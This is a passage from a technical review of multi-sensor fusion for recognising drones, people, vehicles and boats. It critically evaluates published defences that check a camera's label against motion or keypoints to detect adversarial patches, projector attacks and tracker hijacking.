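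A drone counts as an opportunity only if it came into view of both cameras, and a single correct report in 28 seconds counts as a success, even if the system called the drone a bird the rest of the time. The 78% is therefore not the share of passing drones that the system finds, or the share of frames it gets right. The improvement over the video camera must come from the other sensors. Smoothing cannot explain it, because adding up a camera's labels over a second never produces "drone" if the camera never gave that label.

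In one logged opportunity, the thermal camera labeled the drone "airplane" four times in a row while the video camera detected nothing, but the microphone labeled it "drone", and so did the system. Near the end, the thermal label changed to "helicopter" and then to "bird", but the other two sensors kept the system's answer correct.

For the 78% result, the team gave all sensors equal weight and required detections from at least two. This requirement also removed all 31 false detections in ten minutes of recordings without a drone. Clouds or insects caused all of them, 28 in the thermal camera and three in the video camera. Requiring two sensors worked well here because the cameras have different weaknesses. Sunlit cloud edges cause errors in the thermal camera, while the video camera's autofocus works poorly against a clear sky.

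The requirement can make the system miss drones at night, because both cameras have to detect a drone that is out of the microphone's range, and the video camera may detect nothing in the dark. It is also unclear how often the fused system mistakes an airplane for a drone, because the pandemic had grounded most of the flights the team needed for that test.

### Drone detectors of 2025 and 2026

Stefanescu, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *WAVE-DETR Multi-Modal Visible and Acoustic Real-Life Drone Detector*, fused features instead of scores. They filmed one model of drone with a smartphone and paired 7,699 images with the second of sound around each. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places boxes more accurately and makes fewer false detections. The camera alone reached 0.702 and the best fused version reached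 0.725. The gain was larger for drones smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels, from 0.486 to 0.540.

The best version was one of 32 that differed in fusion method, starting weights and a training setting. Fifteen did better than the camera alone, two did equally well and 15 did worse, with the lowest at 0.664. When the most successful fusion method started from the same general-purpose weights as the camera-only detector, it scored between 0.695 and 0.708, so some of the improvement may come from better starting weights and not from the sound. The relative gain was larger on footage with unfamiliar backgrounds, weather and light, up to 5.8% overall and 15.3% for small drones.

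Elaborate fusion is not always more accurate than a plain average. Golovchits and colleagues classified drones from colour video, sound and radio signals, and Dempster–Shafer fusion did no better than averaging the probabilities. Giving the classifiers evidential output layers raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, so the benefit came from the classifiers rather than the fusion rule. Temporarily excluding a sensor when its uncertainty was high reduced accuracy, unless the thresholds were set so that sensors were almost never excluded.

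A second sensor can help much more in bad conditions than in good ones. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) reports that sound alone detected drones with 99.88% accuracy on clean recordings, so radar could add almost nothing. When the noise was only 6 decibels weaker than the signal, detection accuracy was 77.76% with sound alone and 93.56% with radar added. Classification was harder, and at the same noise level radar raised its accuracy only from 25.27% to 39.13%. The experiment apparently left the radar data clean, but heavy rain might degrade it.

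Some published comparisons do not isolate the effect of a cue. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone detection, lists 98.0% accuracy for a system that uses sound and 99.3% for one that uses sound and video, but these come from separate studies. *A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition* (2025) reports excellent results from radar, sound, colour video and infrared video, but some classes occur in only one sensor's data, so a model could predict the class partly from which sensor supplied the data.

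### Recognising people by face, voice and motion

Farhadipour and colleagues had far more test data than the drone researchers. They used CANDOR, a collection of webcam conversations between strangers, and trained their system to tell 1,429 speakers apart. The test set contains 19,426 clips of 4 to 16 seconds. Separate classifiers identified the right person in 97.33% of clips by face, 97.26% by voice and 75.40% by upper-body motion.

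The average accuracy for motion combines two very different results. Of the speakers, 679 had only one recorded conversation, or session, so their training and test clips both came from it. Motion identified these people 99.93% of the time, more often than face or voice did. For the other 750, the test clips came from a different session from the training clips, and motion's accuracy fell to about 68%.

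The researchers attribute the fall to changes in things like camera angle, speaking style and surroundings. The motion network takes 16 frames from each clip, between a quarter of a second and a second apart, so it records gestures only coarsely. It may well have recognised people's clothes or rooms, which are useful for identifying someone within one call but are little help the following week.

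The researchers simulated missing cues in the fused system by replacing a cue's features with zeros, or by partly zeroing them and adding noise. The table shows the percentage of clips the system identified correctly with different cues available.

| Cues available | Same session | Different session | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 99.17 | 95.61 | 96.42 |
| Voice | 97.52 | 95.72 | 96.13 |
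| Motion | 99.76 | 65.76 | 73.53 |
| Face and voice | 99.82 | 98.90 | 99.11 |
| Face and motion | 99.68 | 96.67 | 97.36 |
| Voice and motion | 98.73 | 93.86 | 94.97 |
| All three | 99.87 | 99.40 | 99.51 |

Combining face and voice cuts the error rate from nearly 4% to 0.89%, and adding motion lowers it to 0.49%. The system still works with only a face or only a voice, though it does about one percentage point worse than a classifier built for that cue alone.

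Adding motion to voice, however, lowers accuracy from 96.13% to 94.97%. The whole loss comes from speakers tested in a different session, for whom accuracy falls by 1.9 points, while for those tested in the same session it rises by 1.2. The confidence network evidently did not reduce motion's weight enough when the session changed. A motion reading from a new session is complete and free of noise, so its quality does not show that it has become a poor guide to identity.

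Whether motion helps also depends on the rest of the system. In the full system, adding motion to face and voice raised accuracy by 0.4 points. The researchers then removed components one after another. The gain fell to 0.2 points after they removed the correction network, to 0.1 after they removed the layers that exchange information between cues, and to zero after they removed the feature gate. When they also removed the confidence weights, adding motion lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and when they also removed the training on noisy and incomplete data, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

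### Sound and picture degraded together

Replacing one cue with zeros imitates a broken sensor, but bad weather often affects several sensors at once. Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AVROBUSTBENCH* with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity, each applied to both the sound and picture of a clip. For rain, they drew drops over the picture and added a recording of heavy rainfall. Wind combines motion blur with gust noise, and smoke combines grey haze with sirens and alarms. Other kinds include snow, frost, crowds, loud concerts and digital faults such as compression. Interference rotates frames at random and silences parts of the sound.

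The models in this benchmark recognise events and actions, such as a baby laughing, rather than the identity of an object, but they also have to combine sound and picture. At the highest severity, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage, the accuracy of the CAV-MAE network fell from 65.5% to 35.5% on VGGSound, a set of clips in 309 classes, and from 88.1% to 58.2% on Kinetics-Sounds, which has 32 classes. Two other networks trained on the same labels lost between 22 and 38 percentage points.

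Less noticeable damage sometimes reduced accuracy more than obvious damage did. Compression generally left the picture clear and the sound audible to people, but it cut CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound to 17.3%, the lowest result for any of the 15 kinds of damage. With rotated frames and gaps in the sound, accuracy was still 54.9%.

Damage to both channels cost more than the two separate losses added together:

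| Points lost by CAV-MAE | Picture damaged | Sound damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 9.5 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 12.6 | 7.1 | 30.0 |

When only one cue is damaged, the other makes up for part of the loss. That help disappears when a single cause, such as a storm, damages both, so tests that damage one sensor at a time will underestimate the storm's effect.

Maharana and colleagues also tried methods that update a model on the damaged clips as they arrive, without being given the right answers. One of these methods reduced average accuracy on VGGSound from 35.5% to 19.1%. Their own method, which gives more weight to clips the model is confident about, raised it to 44.1%, still 21 points below the accuracy on clean clips.

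### Objects that one sensor finds and another misses

Even in good weather, the better sensor can change from one object to the next. Many self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector over the same road scenes. They recorded which detectors found each of about 0.4 million labelled objects. Their most detailed results cover 187,544 objects from one dataset, nuScenes. The table gives percentages of objects.

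| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| Within 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

The camera was the only sensor to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. The difference comes from LiDAR, which finds 71% of trucks but only 45% of cones, while the camera finds about the same share of each (49% and 47%). A cone is small, so few laser pulses hit it. Objects that only the camera finds are most common between 10 and 30 metres away, where pulses are already sparse but the image still has enough detail. A system that always gives LiDAR more weight at short range will therefore get some cones wrong.

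These figures also show that the two sensors tend to miss the same objects. Both miss 31% of the objects, compared with the roughly 21% expected if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. The correlation rises with distance, from about 0.16 within 10 metres to about 0.5 beyond 50 metres. The second sensor therefore gives the least independent help with distant objects, which each sensor alone is most likely to miss.

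The percentages depend on the detectors. With an older camera detector, the share of pedestrians found only by the camera fell from 13.7% to 6.4%, but this share was higher for pedestrians than for cars with every camera detector tested. The study counts missed objects but not false detections, and it does not separate results by weather.

Cao and colleagues used the pattern to map how reliable each sensor is likely to be at each position around the car, then added the map to four existing fusion detectors. The largest gain in mAP was 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The detector whose own fusion already adapted best to the scene gained only 0.1 points, which could be chance. They also tried a map with random values in one detector, and it lowered mAP by 0.2 points.

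### When a further cue helps

Adding a cue corrects some errors and introduces others, so the total can fall or rise. Among the 19,426 clips of speakers, adding motion to face and voice reduced the number of errors by about 78, while adding motion to voice alone increased it by about 225. The motion cue was the same in both cases, so its accuracy alone could not have predicted whether adding it would reduce errors.

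A cue can correct the others only when it is right and they are wrong. *Integrated Multimodal AI System for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning, Object Sensing, and Damage Analysis* (2026) compares thermal and visible cameras on 40 drone recordings. On average, the thermal detector reported a drone in 91.8% of frames, the visible one in 44.2%, and at least one of them in 94.2%. The visible detector therefore reported a drone in about 29% of the frames the thermal one missed, which is lower than its overall rate. Those frames still matter because the thermal camera tends to fail when a drone passes in front of sun-warmed buildings, and the visible camera does not depend on the temperature difference between drone and background. However, accepting a detection from either camera (an OR rule) also lets through the false detections of both.

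A further cue adds little if the existing ones are almost always right, as with radar and clean sound, or if the same conditions, such as fog, defeat all of them. In *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025), four multimodal detectors tested on images taken from drones score 55% to 71% under cloud but only 29% to 33% in fog. Weighting the sensors differently cannot recover detail that none of them recorded.

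Better equipment can sometimes recover a cue that is lost at a distance. The Halmstad microphone worked up to about 45 metres, but an earlier team used 120 microphones to detect one of the same drone models at 160 metres. Tegler, Modig and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Localization of Drones and UAVs Using Sound and Vision*, located drones by sound alone at up to several hundred metres. They left combining sound with the camera to future work, so it is still unknown how many camera errors sound would correct at that range.

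An extra cue makes identification worse when it is often wrong and the fusion rule gives it too much weight. A fusion method may also not be worth using if it improves on only the weaker sensor. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes one way of fusing thermal and visible images that was consistently more accurate than the visible camera but no more accurate than the thermal camera alone.

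Designers can estimate this balance before deployment by counting corrected and spoiled cases separately for each kind of object, distance and type of weather. Sometimes they will find that no weighting is good enough. Cao and colleagues found that both detectors missed about 91% of objects that were more than 50 metres away and returned fewer than five laser points. Their rule for such cases is to report low confidence.

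## Checking the label against motion

A truck and a pedestrian rarely move alike, so a system can test a camera's label by checking whether the object moves as that class normally does. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2023, applies this idea to road traffic as a defence against relabelling attacks. Later researchers have used it as a baseline.

### A class predicted from the track

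PercepGuard receives the sequence of boxes for each tracked object and no part of the image itself. It passes the boxes one at a time to a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence and updates it at each step. If $b_i$ again stands for the position and size of the box in frame $i$, and $g_i$ is the summary after that frame, then

$$g_i = R(b_i,\, g_{i-1}), \qquad c'_i = \text{the class with the highest score in } C(g_i),$$

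where $R$ is the learned update and $C$ is a final layer that turns the summary into one score per class. After a minimum number of frames, the software compares $c'_i$ with the detector's class and raises an alarm if they differ.

Man and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K, a set of American dashcam videos, with five classes: bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. From each track, the network learns from the shape of the object's box and its position in the picture as well as its motion. Pedestrians have tall, narrow boxes and cars have wide ones. A car ahead tends to stay near the centre of the picture, while people on the pavement tend to drift towards the edge as the camera approaches. Pedestrians in these videos also appear more often on the right, because Americans drive on that side, so the researchers advise against using the network in Britain without further training.

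On unspoofed videos, the class predicted from the track was right 95% of the time, so the false-alarm rate was about 5%. Accuracy levelled off after four or five frames. Man and colleagues calculate that this would take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but the test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second. Five frames from the faster camera would show far less movement.

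Because the network never receives pixels, the check works the same way whatever caused the wrong label. Man and colleagues compared it with NIC, which looks for abnormal activity inside an image classifier. NIC could not detect attacks that used real photographs of people, because these cause no abnormal activity. PercepGuard checks motion instead, and a car behind a photograph of a person still moves like a car.

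### Attackers who know about the check

The main simulations used patches that make the detector classify a car as a person, a mistake that could make the vehicle behind brake hard on a motorway. Attackers who did not know about PercepGuard relabelled 83% to 93% of the cars, depending on patch size, and PercepGuard flagged at least 99.6% of those.

The adaptive attackers calculated patches that would make the detector output "person" and draw boxes that the recurrent network would also classify as "person". The patches were 20, 40 or 60 pixels square, in a picture 416 pixels wide, and the largest would cover the whole back of most cars. In the table, "relabelled" is a percentage of all the objects attacked, and "flagged" is a percentage of the relabelled ones.

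| Data and inputs | What the attacker alters | Relabelled | Flagged | Relabelled and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, boxes only | Camera, small patch | 73.3 | 98.7 | 0.9 |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Camera, medium patch | 80.5 | 90.3 | 7.8 |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Camera, large patch | 87.6 | 85.7 | 12.6 |
| Simulator, boxes and speeds | Camera, large patch | 88.8 | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Simulator, boxes and speeds | Camera and LiDAR | 89.9 | 97.9 | 1.9 |
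| Simulator, boxes and speeds | Camera and speed sensor | 90.5 | 85.3 | 13.3 |
| Simulator, boxes and speeds | All three | 90.9 | 72.7 | 24.8 |

On BDD100K, attackers who also tried to pass PercepGuard's check relabelled somewhat fewer cars with the largest patch, 88% compared with 93% for attackers who ignored the check. But about one attempt in eight now changed the label without setting off an alarm.

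These attackers could succeed because the label and the boxes share a channel, so a patch that changes the label can also change the height and width of the box. Zhang and colleagues found in their review that tracking and motion prediction can amplify detection errors, although an attack that exploits this must be precise and continue from frame to frame.

How much protection remains depends on how far the attacker can move the boxes. Man and colleagues altered 181 box sequences directly to find the smallest change that would fool the network. For more than 87% of them, the altered boxes overlapped the originals by half or less. A patch on the car can rarely shift a box that far. A projector strong enough to alter everything in view except the sky gives the attacker much more freedom to move the boxes. In a simulation of that attack, PercepGuard flagged only 42% of the relabelled cars. The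 paper's formula gives a success rate without an alarm of about half of all attempts, but its table lists 63%.

### What the vehicle's own speed adds

A dashcam records motion relative to the car that carries it. Suppose that car is following a truck at 30 miles an hour and the gap between them stays the same. The truck's box barely moves, but neither does the box of a person standing in front of a parked car. An attacker who makes the truck's box tall and narrow may therefore have done enough. The car's own speed separates the two cases, because

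$$v_{\text{object}} = v_{\text{own}} + v_{\text{relative}}.$$

The truck is travelling at 30 + 0 = 30 miles an hour, and nobody walks that fast.

Man and colleagues added both velocities to each box as extra inputs to PercepGuard, so that the network could learn how they relate instead of calculating this sum explicitly. They used video from a driving simulator, with three classes: vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. PercepGuard flagged 99.4% of the relabelled objects when the attacker could alter only the camera image, and 96.9% in the projector attack.

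On untampered video, accuracy stayed near 92% with or without the speeds. Boxes alone are usually enough to recognise a car unless someone has tampered with them.

The rise from 85.7% to 99.4% probably overstates the benefit of adding speed data, because the videos also changed. The lower figure comes from real videos with five classes and the higher one from simulated videos with three. The false-alarm rate on the simulated videos was 8%, so the paper's headline result of 5% false alarms with 99% detection combines two experiments.

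The benefit also depends on an accurate speed sensor. If the attacker also forges that sensor's reading, detection falls back to 85.3%, whereas forging the LiDAR's relative velocity lowers detection by only 1.5 points. The network can estimate relative velocity from the boxes, since a box grows as the gap closes, but it has no similar way to estimate the car's own speed.

In trials on real vehicles, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it with a dashcam through a parking garage and, at night, along a campus street. In other runs they used a small projector. They displayed photographs of people and stop signs, as well as calculated patches, and PercepGuard flagged 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses involved photographs of people shown while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a normal walking speed.

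These trials are weaker evidence about adaptive attackers than the total suggests. The screen was only big enough for the smallest of the simulated patches, which PercepGuard had handled well even without speed data. The researchers estimate that the largest patch would need a 120-inch screen costing about $40,000. The adaptive patches also worked less well on the road than in simulation because the boxes the attacker was trying to control were less stable.

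### Disguised boats in a harbour

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, applied the same idea to harbours threatened by drone boats, but used a separate sensor to measure motion. In this design, a shore camera classifies the vessel and radar tracks it. An attacker can repaint or rebuild a boat, but its new appearance does not change the speed and course that radar measures.

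Attackers already use physical disguise. Reifschneider cites reports from the Red Sea that Houthi forces used fishing boats as camouflage and that dummies on board made uncrewed boats look crewed. Such disguises require no knowledge of the camera's software and can also fool a human lookout.

A printed patch would be a simpler way to get a false label, so Reifschneider also tested patches by adding them digitally to pictures of drone boats. None of the 420 attempts changed a hostile label to a benign one. However, patches suppressed detections in up to 29% of attempts when the attacker had designed them on a closely related model, and in 5% to 8% when the attacker had only a model of a different type. Because the boat still produces a radar track, a simple cross-check can catch suppression by raising an alarm when a track has no matching camera detection.

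Relabelling may still be possible, despite no successes in 420 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.7%. They were not independent, because they reused a few dozen pictures and one method of making patches, so the uncertainty is greater. Reifschneider also points to an earlier patch that changed "car" to "bus" in over 90% of trials.

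The motion check therefore applies to a boat that the camera has already labelled as harmless. There are no public recordings of drone-boat attacks to train on, so Reifschneider modelled only normal traffic. The data came from a week of AIS messages (ships' broadcasts of their name, type and position) on the US coast and included 95,849 tracks of harmless vessels.

The design has two simple checks, a limit on speed and a limit on closing rate, which is how fast the distance to the protected site shrinks. Each class has its own limits, chosen to flag about 5% of a set of harmless approaches, but classes with too few examples share a limit.

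To simulate an attack, Reifschneider kept a harmless boat's recorded approach up to a chosen distance and replaced the rest with a run towards the site at constant speed. The main results are for boats labelled as recreational that began a direct run within 4 nautical miles (7.4 km), at 15 to 20 knots (28 to 37 km/h). The closing-rate check flagged 94% to 95% of these, and the speed check flagged 12%. Recreational boats often pass a harbour quickly, so the speed check has to allow them a high limit, but they seldom head straight for a berth at such speeds. Most of the 12% were boats whose recorded, harmless movement also exceeded the limit, so the figure overstates how well the speed check detects attacks.

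The speed check is still useful because a boat on a slanting course closes distance more slowly than it travels. A fast boat on such a course may pass the closing-rate check but fail the speed check.

These two limits did better than statistical models that scored many features of the track at once. The best model flagged about 80% of the same runs, and the others flagged less than 15%. The extra features may have diluted the one that mattered.

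The camera's label contributed little to the main result. When Reifschneider gave every class the same closing-rate limit, so that the label no longer affected the check, detection for recreational boats fell only from 94–95% to 90–91%. The label seemed to matter far more for sailing boats, where the shared limit reduced detection from all nine runs to none, but those nine runs came from only five recorded trips.

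At least one of the two checks flagged 37 of the 757 harmless approaches that Reifschneider set aside for testing, a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. Recreational boats made only 253 of the approaches but caused 31 of the false alarms, a rate of 12.3%, compared with 1.2% for all other vessels. This is a problem because "recreational" is the most plausible label for a fast boat in disguise. False alarms were even more common near the site. In replays that began within 4 nautical miles, with boats moving at speeds typical of the fastest in their class, the closing-rate check flagged 27% before the simulated attack began.

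### The cost of moving like something else

The attacker in PercepGuard's tests forges the picture and leaves the vehicle's real motion alone. If radar measures the motion accurately, the attacker has to change how the boat actually moves, and this costs time. Suppose $c$ is the highest closing rate that the check accepts for the claimed class. A boat that starts at distance $R$ and stays within the limit needs at least

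$$T = \frac{R}{c}$$

to reach the site. A hull built for 40 knots is then not much better than a slower one, and the defenders have longer to look again or send a patrol boat. Reifschneider presents this as what the checks achieve. They restrict how an attacker can approach, but they do not guarantee that anyone will recognise the boat as hostile, and a boat that stays within both limits raises no alarm.

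The two attacks that PercepGuard missed in the parking garage and street trials show the same limit on the attacker. The truck passed as a person only while it moved at walking pace. At that speed a needless stop does little harm, and Man and colleagues point out that a human driver would have time to intervene.

An alarm helps only if it comes early enough and someone acts on it. For direct runs at 15 to 20 knots that began 6 or 12 nautical miles out, the closing-rate check gave 15 to 21 minutes' warning. For faster runs that began within 4 nautical miles, the median warning was 2.3 minutes. Reifschneider leaves to future work whether such alarms would improve what harbour staff do or simply tire them out.

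The study also makes several assumptions in the defender's favour. The simulated boats change speed instantly and then hold it. The 121 replays that began within 4 nautical miles at class-typical speeds come from only 56 recorded trips. AIS reports stand in for radar, so the tracks contain no radar noise or false echoes and leave out small boats that do not broadcast. The study also assumes that software matches each radar track to the right boat in the picture and that the attacker cannot falsify the radar measurement.

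The assumption that the camera always gives the disguised boat a benign label favours the attacker, and no experiment tested whether a real disguise would achieve that. Reifschneider recommends using the results to compare checks and choose what to test next, but says they cannot show how well the checks would work in a real harbour.

### Letting motion overrule the label

An alarm from PercepGuard or the harbour checks does not establish what the object is. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for road vehicles that also supplies a replacement label. One part of its network predicts a class mainly from appearance, using features that the detector has already calculated. The other predicts a class from nine numbers per frame, which give the object's position, size, velocity and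 acceleration.

The system measures the disagreement between the two sets of class probabilities, $P^{\text{vis}}$ for appearance and $P^{\text{kin}}$ for motion, as

$$E = D(P^{\text{kin}} \,\|\, P^{\text{vis}}) + D(P^{\text{vis}} \,\|\, P^{\text{kin}}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $E$ is 0.2 or less, the system keeps the label from appearance. If $E$ is higher, it raises an alarm and uses the label from motion.

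With two classes, $E$ is zero when both parts give the same probabilities. If appearance gives "person" 0.9 and motion gives it 0.1, $E$ is about 3.5. If motion gives it 0.7, $E$ is about 0.27. This is still above the threshold, although both parts give "person" the higher probability, so the alarm goes off but the label stays the same.

The network processes slow changes in motion separately from rapid jitter, which many trackers smooth away as noise. Jitter helps reveal an attack because the box around an attacked object tends to shake from frame to frame, as the boxes did in Man and colleagues' road trials. The system therefore detects both side effects of the attack and movement that doesn't fit the object's label. When Liu and colleagues removed the jitter component, detection of patch attacks fell from 93.5% to 78.5%.

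The tests used recordings from three driving datasets (nuScenes, KITTI and BDD100K) with simulated patches and projections added. On nuScenes with large patches, the new system detected 93.5% of relabelled objects and restored the correct label for 92.1%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. PhySense, an earlier method that combines texture, motion and relations between objects, detected 91.5% and corrected 86.5%, with 8.8% false alarms. PhySense did slightly better on BDD100K with small projected patterns, correcting 76.2% of labels compared with the new system's 75.8%.

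PercepGuard had a false-alarm rate of 23.6% in this comparison, far above the 5% that Man and colleagues measured on BDD100K. The difference may come from the change of data. When Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard on simulated video and tested it on real video, its false-alarm rate rose to 17%. The newer system also lost accuracy when Liu and colleagues connected it to a type of detector it had not trained with. With medium patches on nuScenes, its detection rate fell from 91.8% to 82.6% and its false-alarm rate doubled to 9.8%.

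Liu and colleagues tested adaptive attackers, who knew the structure and parameters of both the detector and the defence. Each attack used a different strategy to make the patched object pass the check. The table gives the results on nuScenes as percentages.

| Attack | Detected | Label corrected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only, unaware of the defence | 93.5 | 92.1 | 4.1 |
| Patch that also smooths the track | 80.5 | 78.6 | 11.8 |
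| Patch that also lowers $E$ | 76.1 | 72.4 | 12.5 |
| Patch that also reduces jitter | 78.4 | 72.5 | 12.1 |

An informed attacker therefore gets about a quarter of successful relabellings past the check. The false-alarm rates in the last column are odd, because honest clips contain no patch, so the rate should not depend on the attack at a fixed threshold. Perhaps the honest examples included other objects in the attacked scenes.

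The motion data still come from the camera under attack, and Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has no control over the tracking software. That assumption matters more here than for a check that only raises alarms, because an attacker who could distort the track and leave the object's appearance alone would cause the rule to replace a correct label with a wrong one. Liu and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that motion is harder to forge than appearance. This is reasonable for a truck with a sticker on it, but less so for an attacker who can shift bounding boxes, as in tracker hijacking.

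### Where motion cannot decide

A motion check reveals very little about objects that stand still. If a sticker makes a detector read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, tracking cannot reveal the change because both kinds of sign are stationary. PercepGuard could flag a stop sign displayed on a moving truck only because real stop signs do not move. An anchored boat likewise has a closing rate of zero whatever it carries.

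Another problem is that a track may be too short to check. PercepGuard needs about five frames, and the harbour checks give no verdict until they have several minutes of reports. An object that comes round a corner or out from behind a breakwater may require a decision before then. A lower minimum would allow earlier decisions, but each would be based on less evidence.

Some classes also move too much alike to tell apart by motion. Man and colleagues argue that a safety check does not need to separate cars, buses and trucks, because all of them are fast and heavy. That is reasonable for a car's braking decisions, but the difference between a quadcopter and a helicopter may matter a great deal to an airport, and the trajectory classifier described earlier sometimes scored those two almost equally. In Liu and colleagues' tests, buses and trucks were the easiest to protect because they change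 speed and direction slowly. Bicycles and pedestrians move more erratically, so their normal tracks overlapped more with the attacked ones. Sharp braking by a vehicle briefly raised $E$ to the alarm threshold even without an attack.

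## Checking the label against keypoints

A motion check compares an object's label with the path of its bounding box, so it works only if the box is on the object. Tracker hijacking moves the box off the object, and if a pedestrian's box drifts at walking pace, its label and motion will still match. VOGUES, a defence by Muller and colleagues, looks for the pedestrian's head, torso and limbs and checks that they are where the box is.

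### How a box leaves its object

Attacks on the detector alone rarely fool a tracker, because the tracker bridges missed detections and waits several frames before starting a new track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), which introduced tracker hijacking, found that an attack on the detector must succeed in over 98% of frames to affect the tracking. According to *ControlLoc* (2024), the attack must sustain that rate across 60 consecutive frames, so it can fail in only one of them.

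Tracker hijacking exploits the same caution. If an attacker slightly shifts an object's box, the tracker treats the shift as real movement and updates its velocity estimate. It then predicts a position further along in the false direction and may no longer match the true detections to the old track, so the false position can outlast the attack. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* reports that altering a single frame can be enough to move an object into or out of a car's path in the tracker's estimate.

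Muller and colleagues tested VOGUES on a different kind of tracker, a neural network that searches each frame for the region most like its target. An attacker hijacks this tracker by diverting the search to another part of the picture. A related suppression attack, called cooling-shrinking, makes the network stop searching, so the tracks disappear.

### From keypoints to an alarm

VOGUES runs alongside the ordinary detector and tracker on the same video. It first crops each object out of the frame so that neighbouring objects do not interfere with pose estimation. For vehicles, a network proposes regions likely to contain a vehicle. Pedestrians are often far away or in a crowd, so a different network calculates how to shift, scale and rotate the picture to isolate one person.

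A pose model then locates the keypoints in each crop. For a person these include the head and joints, and for a vehicle there are up to 20, such as wheels and the corners of bumpers. The model leaves out points that aren't visible, so a car half hidden by a hedge has fewer keypoints. Software removes duplicate sets, converts the positions to full-frame coordinates, and uses earlier frames to correct errors.

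VOGUES next draws the smallest upright box that contains all of an object's keypoints. It compares this box, $K$, with each tracked box, $T$, by their intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(T,K) = \frac{\text{area}(T \cap K)}{\text{area}(T \cup K)}.$$

The result is 1 if the boxes coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. VOGUES accepts a tracked box and a keypoint set as a possible pair if the result is at least 0.5.

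For each class, the software counts the tracked boxes and the keypoint sets and raises an alarm if the numbers differ. This catches relabelling, because a car labelled "person" adds a tracked person without adding a person's keypoints. It also catches suppression, which leaves keypoints without a box. If the numbers are equal, the software looks for a maximum bipartite matching, the largest group of pairs in which no box or keypoint set appears twice. It raises an alarm if any box or set is left over.

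The last test is meant to catch keypoints that are in the right place but implausibly arranged, such as those of a running person whose limbs suddenly point in all directions. A recurrent network, trained on sequences of keypoints from about 13,600 ordinary videos, uses the previous frames to predict the next set. A final layer compares the prediction with the keypoints found and gives a validity score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 sets off an alarm.

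### Two pedestrians and one displaced box

Suppose pedestrians A and B stand 300 pixels apart. Each tracked box is 60 pixels wide and 160 high. Inside it, the box around the pedestrian's keypoints is 52 by 148. Without an attack, the overlap between each pedestrian's two boxes is 7,696/9,600, or 0.80. An attacker then moves B's tracked box 200 pixels farther from A.

| | A's keypoints | B's keypoints |
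|---|---|---|
| A's tracked box | 0.80 | 0 |
| B's tracked box, displaced | 0 | 0 |

There are two boxes and two keypoint sets, so the counts agree. But the software can form only one pair, and it raises an alarm.

The one-to-one rule matters if the attacker instead moves B's box exactly onto A. Both tracked boxes then overlap A's keypoints by 0.80, so a check that only required each box to contain a person would pass. The one-to-one rule allows A's keypoints to match only one of the boxes, and B's keypoints match neither.

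Measuring overlap also catches an enlarged box. An attacker might stretch a parked car's box into the road to make an approaching car brake. All the keypoints would still lie inside the box, but if B's box grew from 60 to 180 pixels wide, the overlap would fall to 0.27.

Small displacements can pass the check. B's box could move 17 pixels sideways, over a quarter of its width, before the overlap dropped below 0.5. The same fraction of the width would be about 15 centimetres for a pedestrian and 70 for a lorry.

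### Detection rates and false alarms

The digital tests used 19,562 images of people and 197 driving videos. Muller and colleagues applied hijacking, cooling-shrinking, relabelling and suppression of the detector's output to each. VOGUES detected 99.49% of the attacks on pedestrians and all of those on vehicles.

The rates were the same for all four attacks because when VOGUES missed one attack on a sample, it missed the others too. The attacks evidently did not disturb the keypoints, so the 99.49% mostly measures how often the pose model works on ordinary pictures. Every digital hijacking moved the box by 200 pixels, so smaller displacements remain untested.

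For the physical tests, the researchers used a small projector to hijack tracks and a 40-inch screen on the back of a vehicle to change its label. VOGUES flagged 95 (94%) of the 101 attacks that had succeeded against the detector or tracker, including all 32 on pedestrians and 63 of 69 on vehicles. The six it missed were similar cases, such as distant vehicles in the dark. The 96.78% in the paper's abstract is the unweighted average of the digital and physical rates, although the digital tests had almost 200 times as many samples.

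False alarms depended heavily on the setting:

| Setting | Honest samples | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,600 | 1.78% |
| Video surveillance | 1,442 | 2.98% |
| Sports tracking | 782 | 20.2% |

The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29% for driving and surveillance together. That is higher than both separate rates, so the three figures cannot all be right. Pooling the samples gives about 2.35%.

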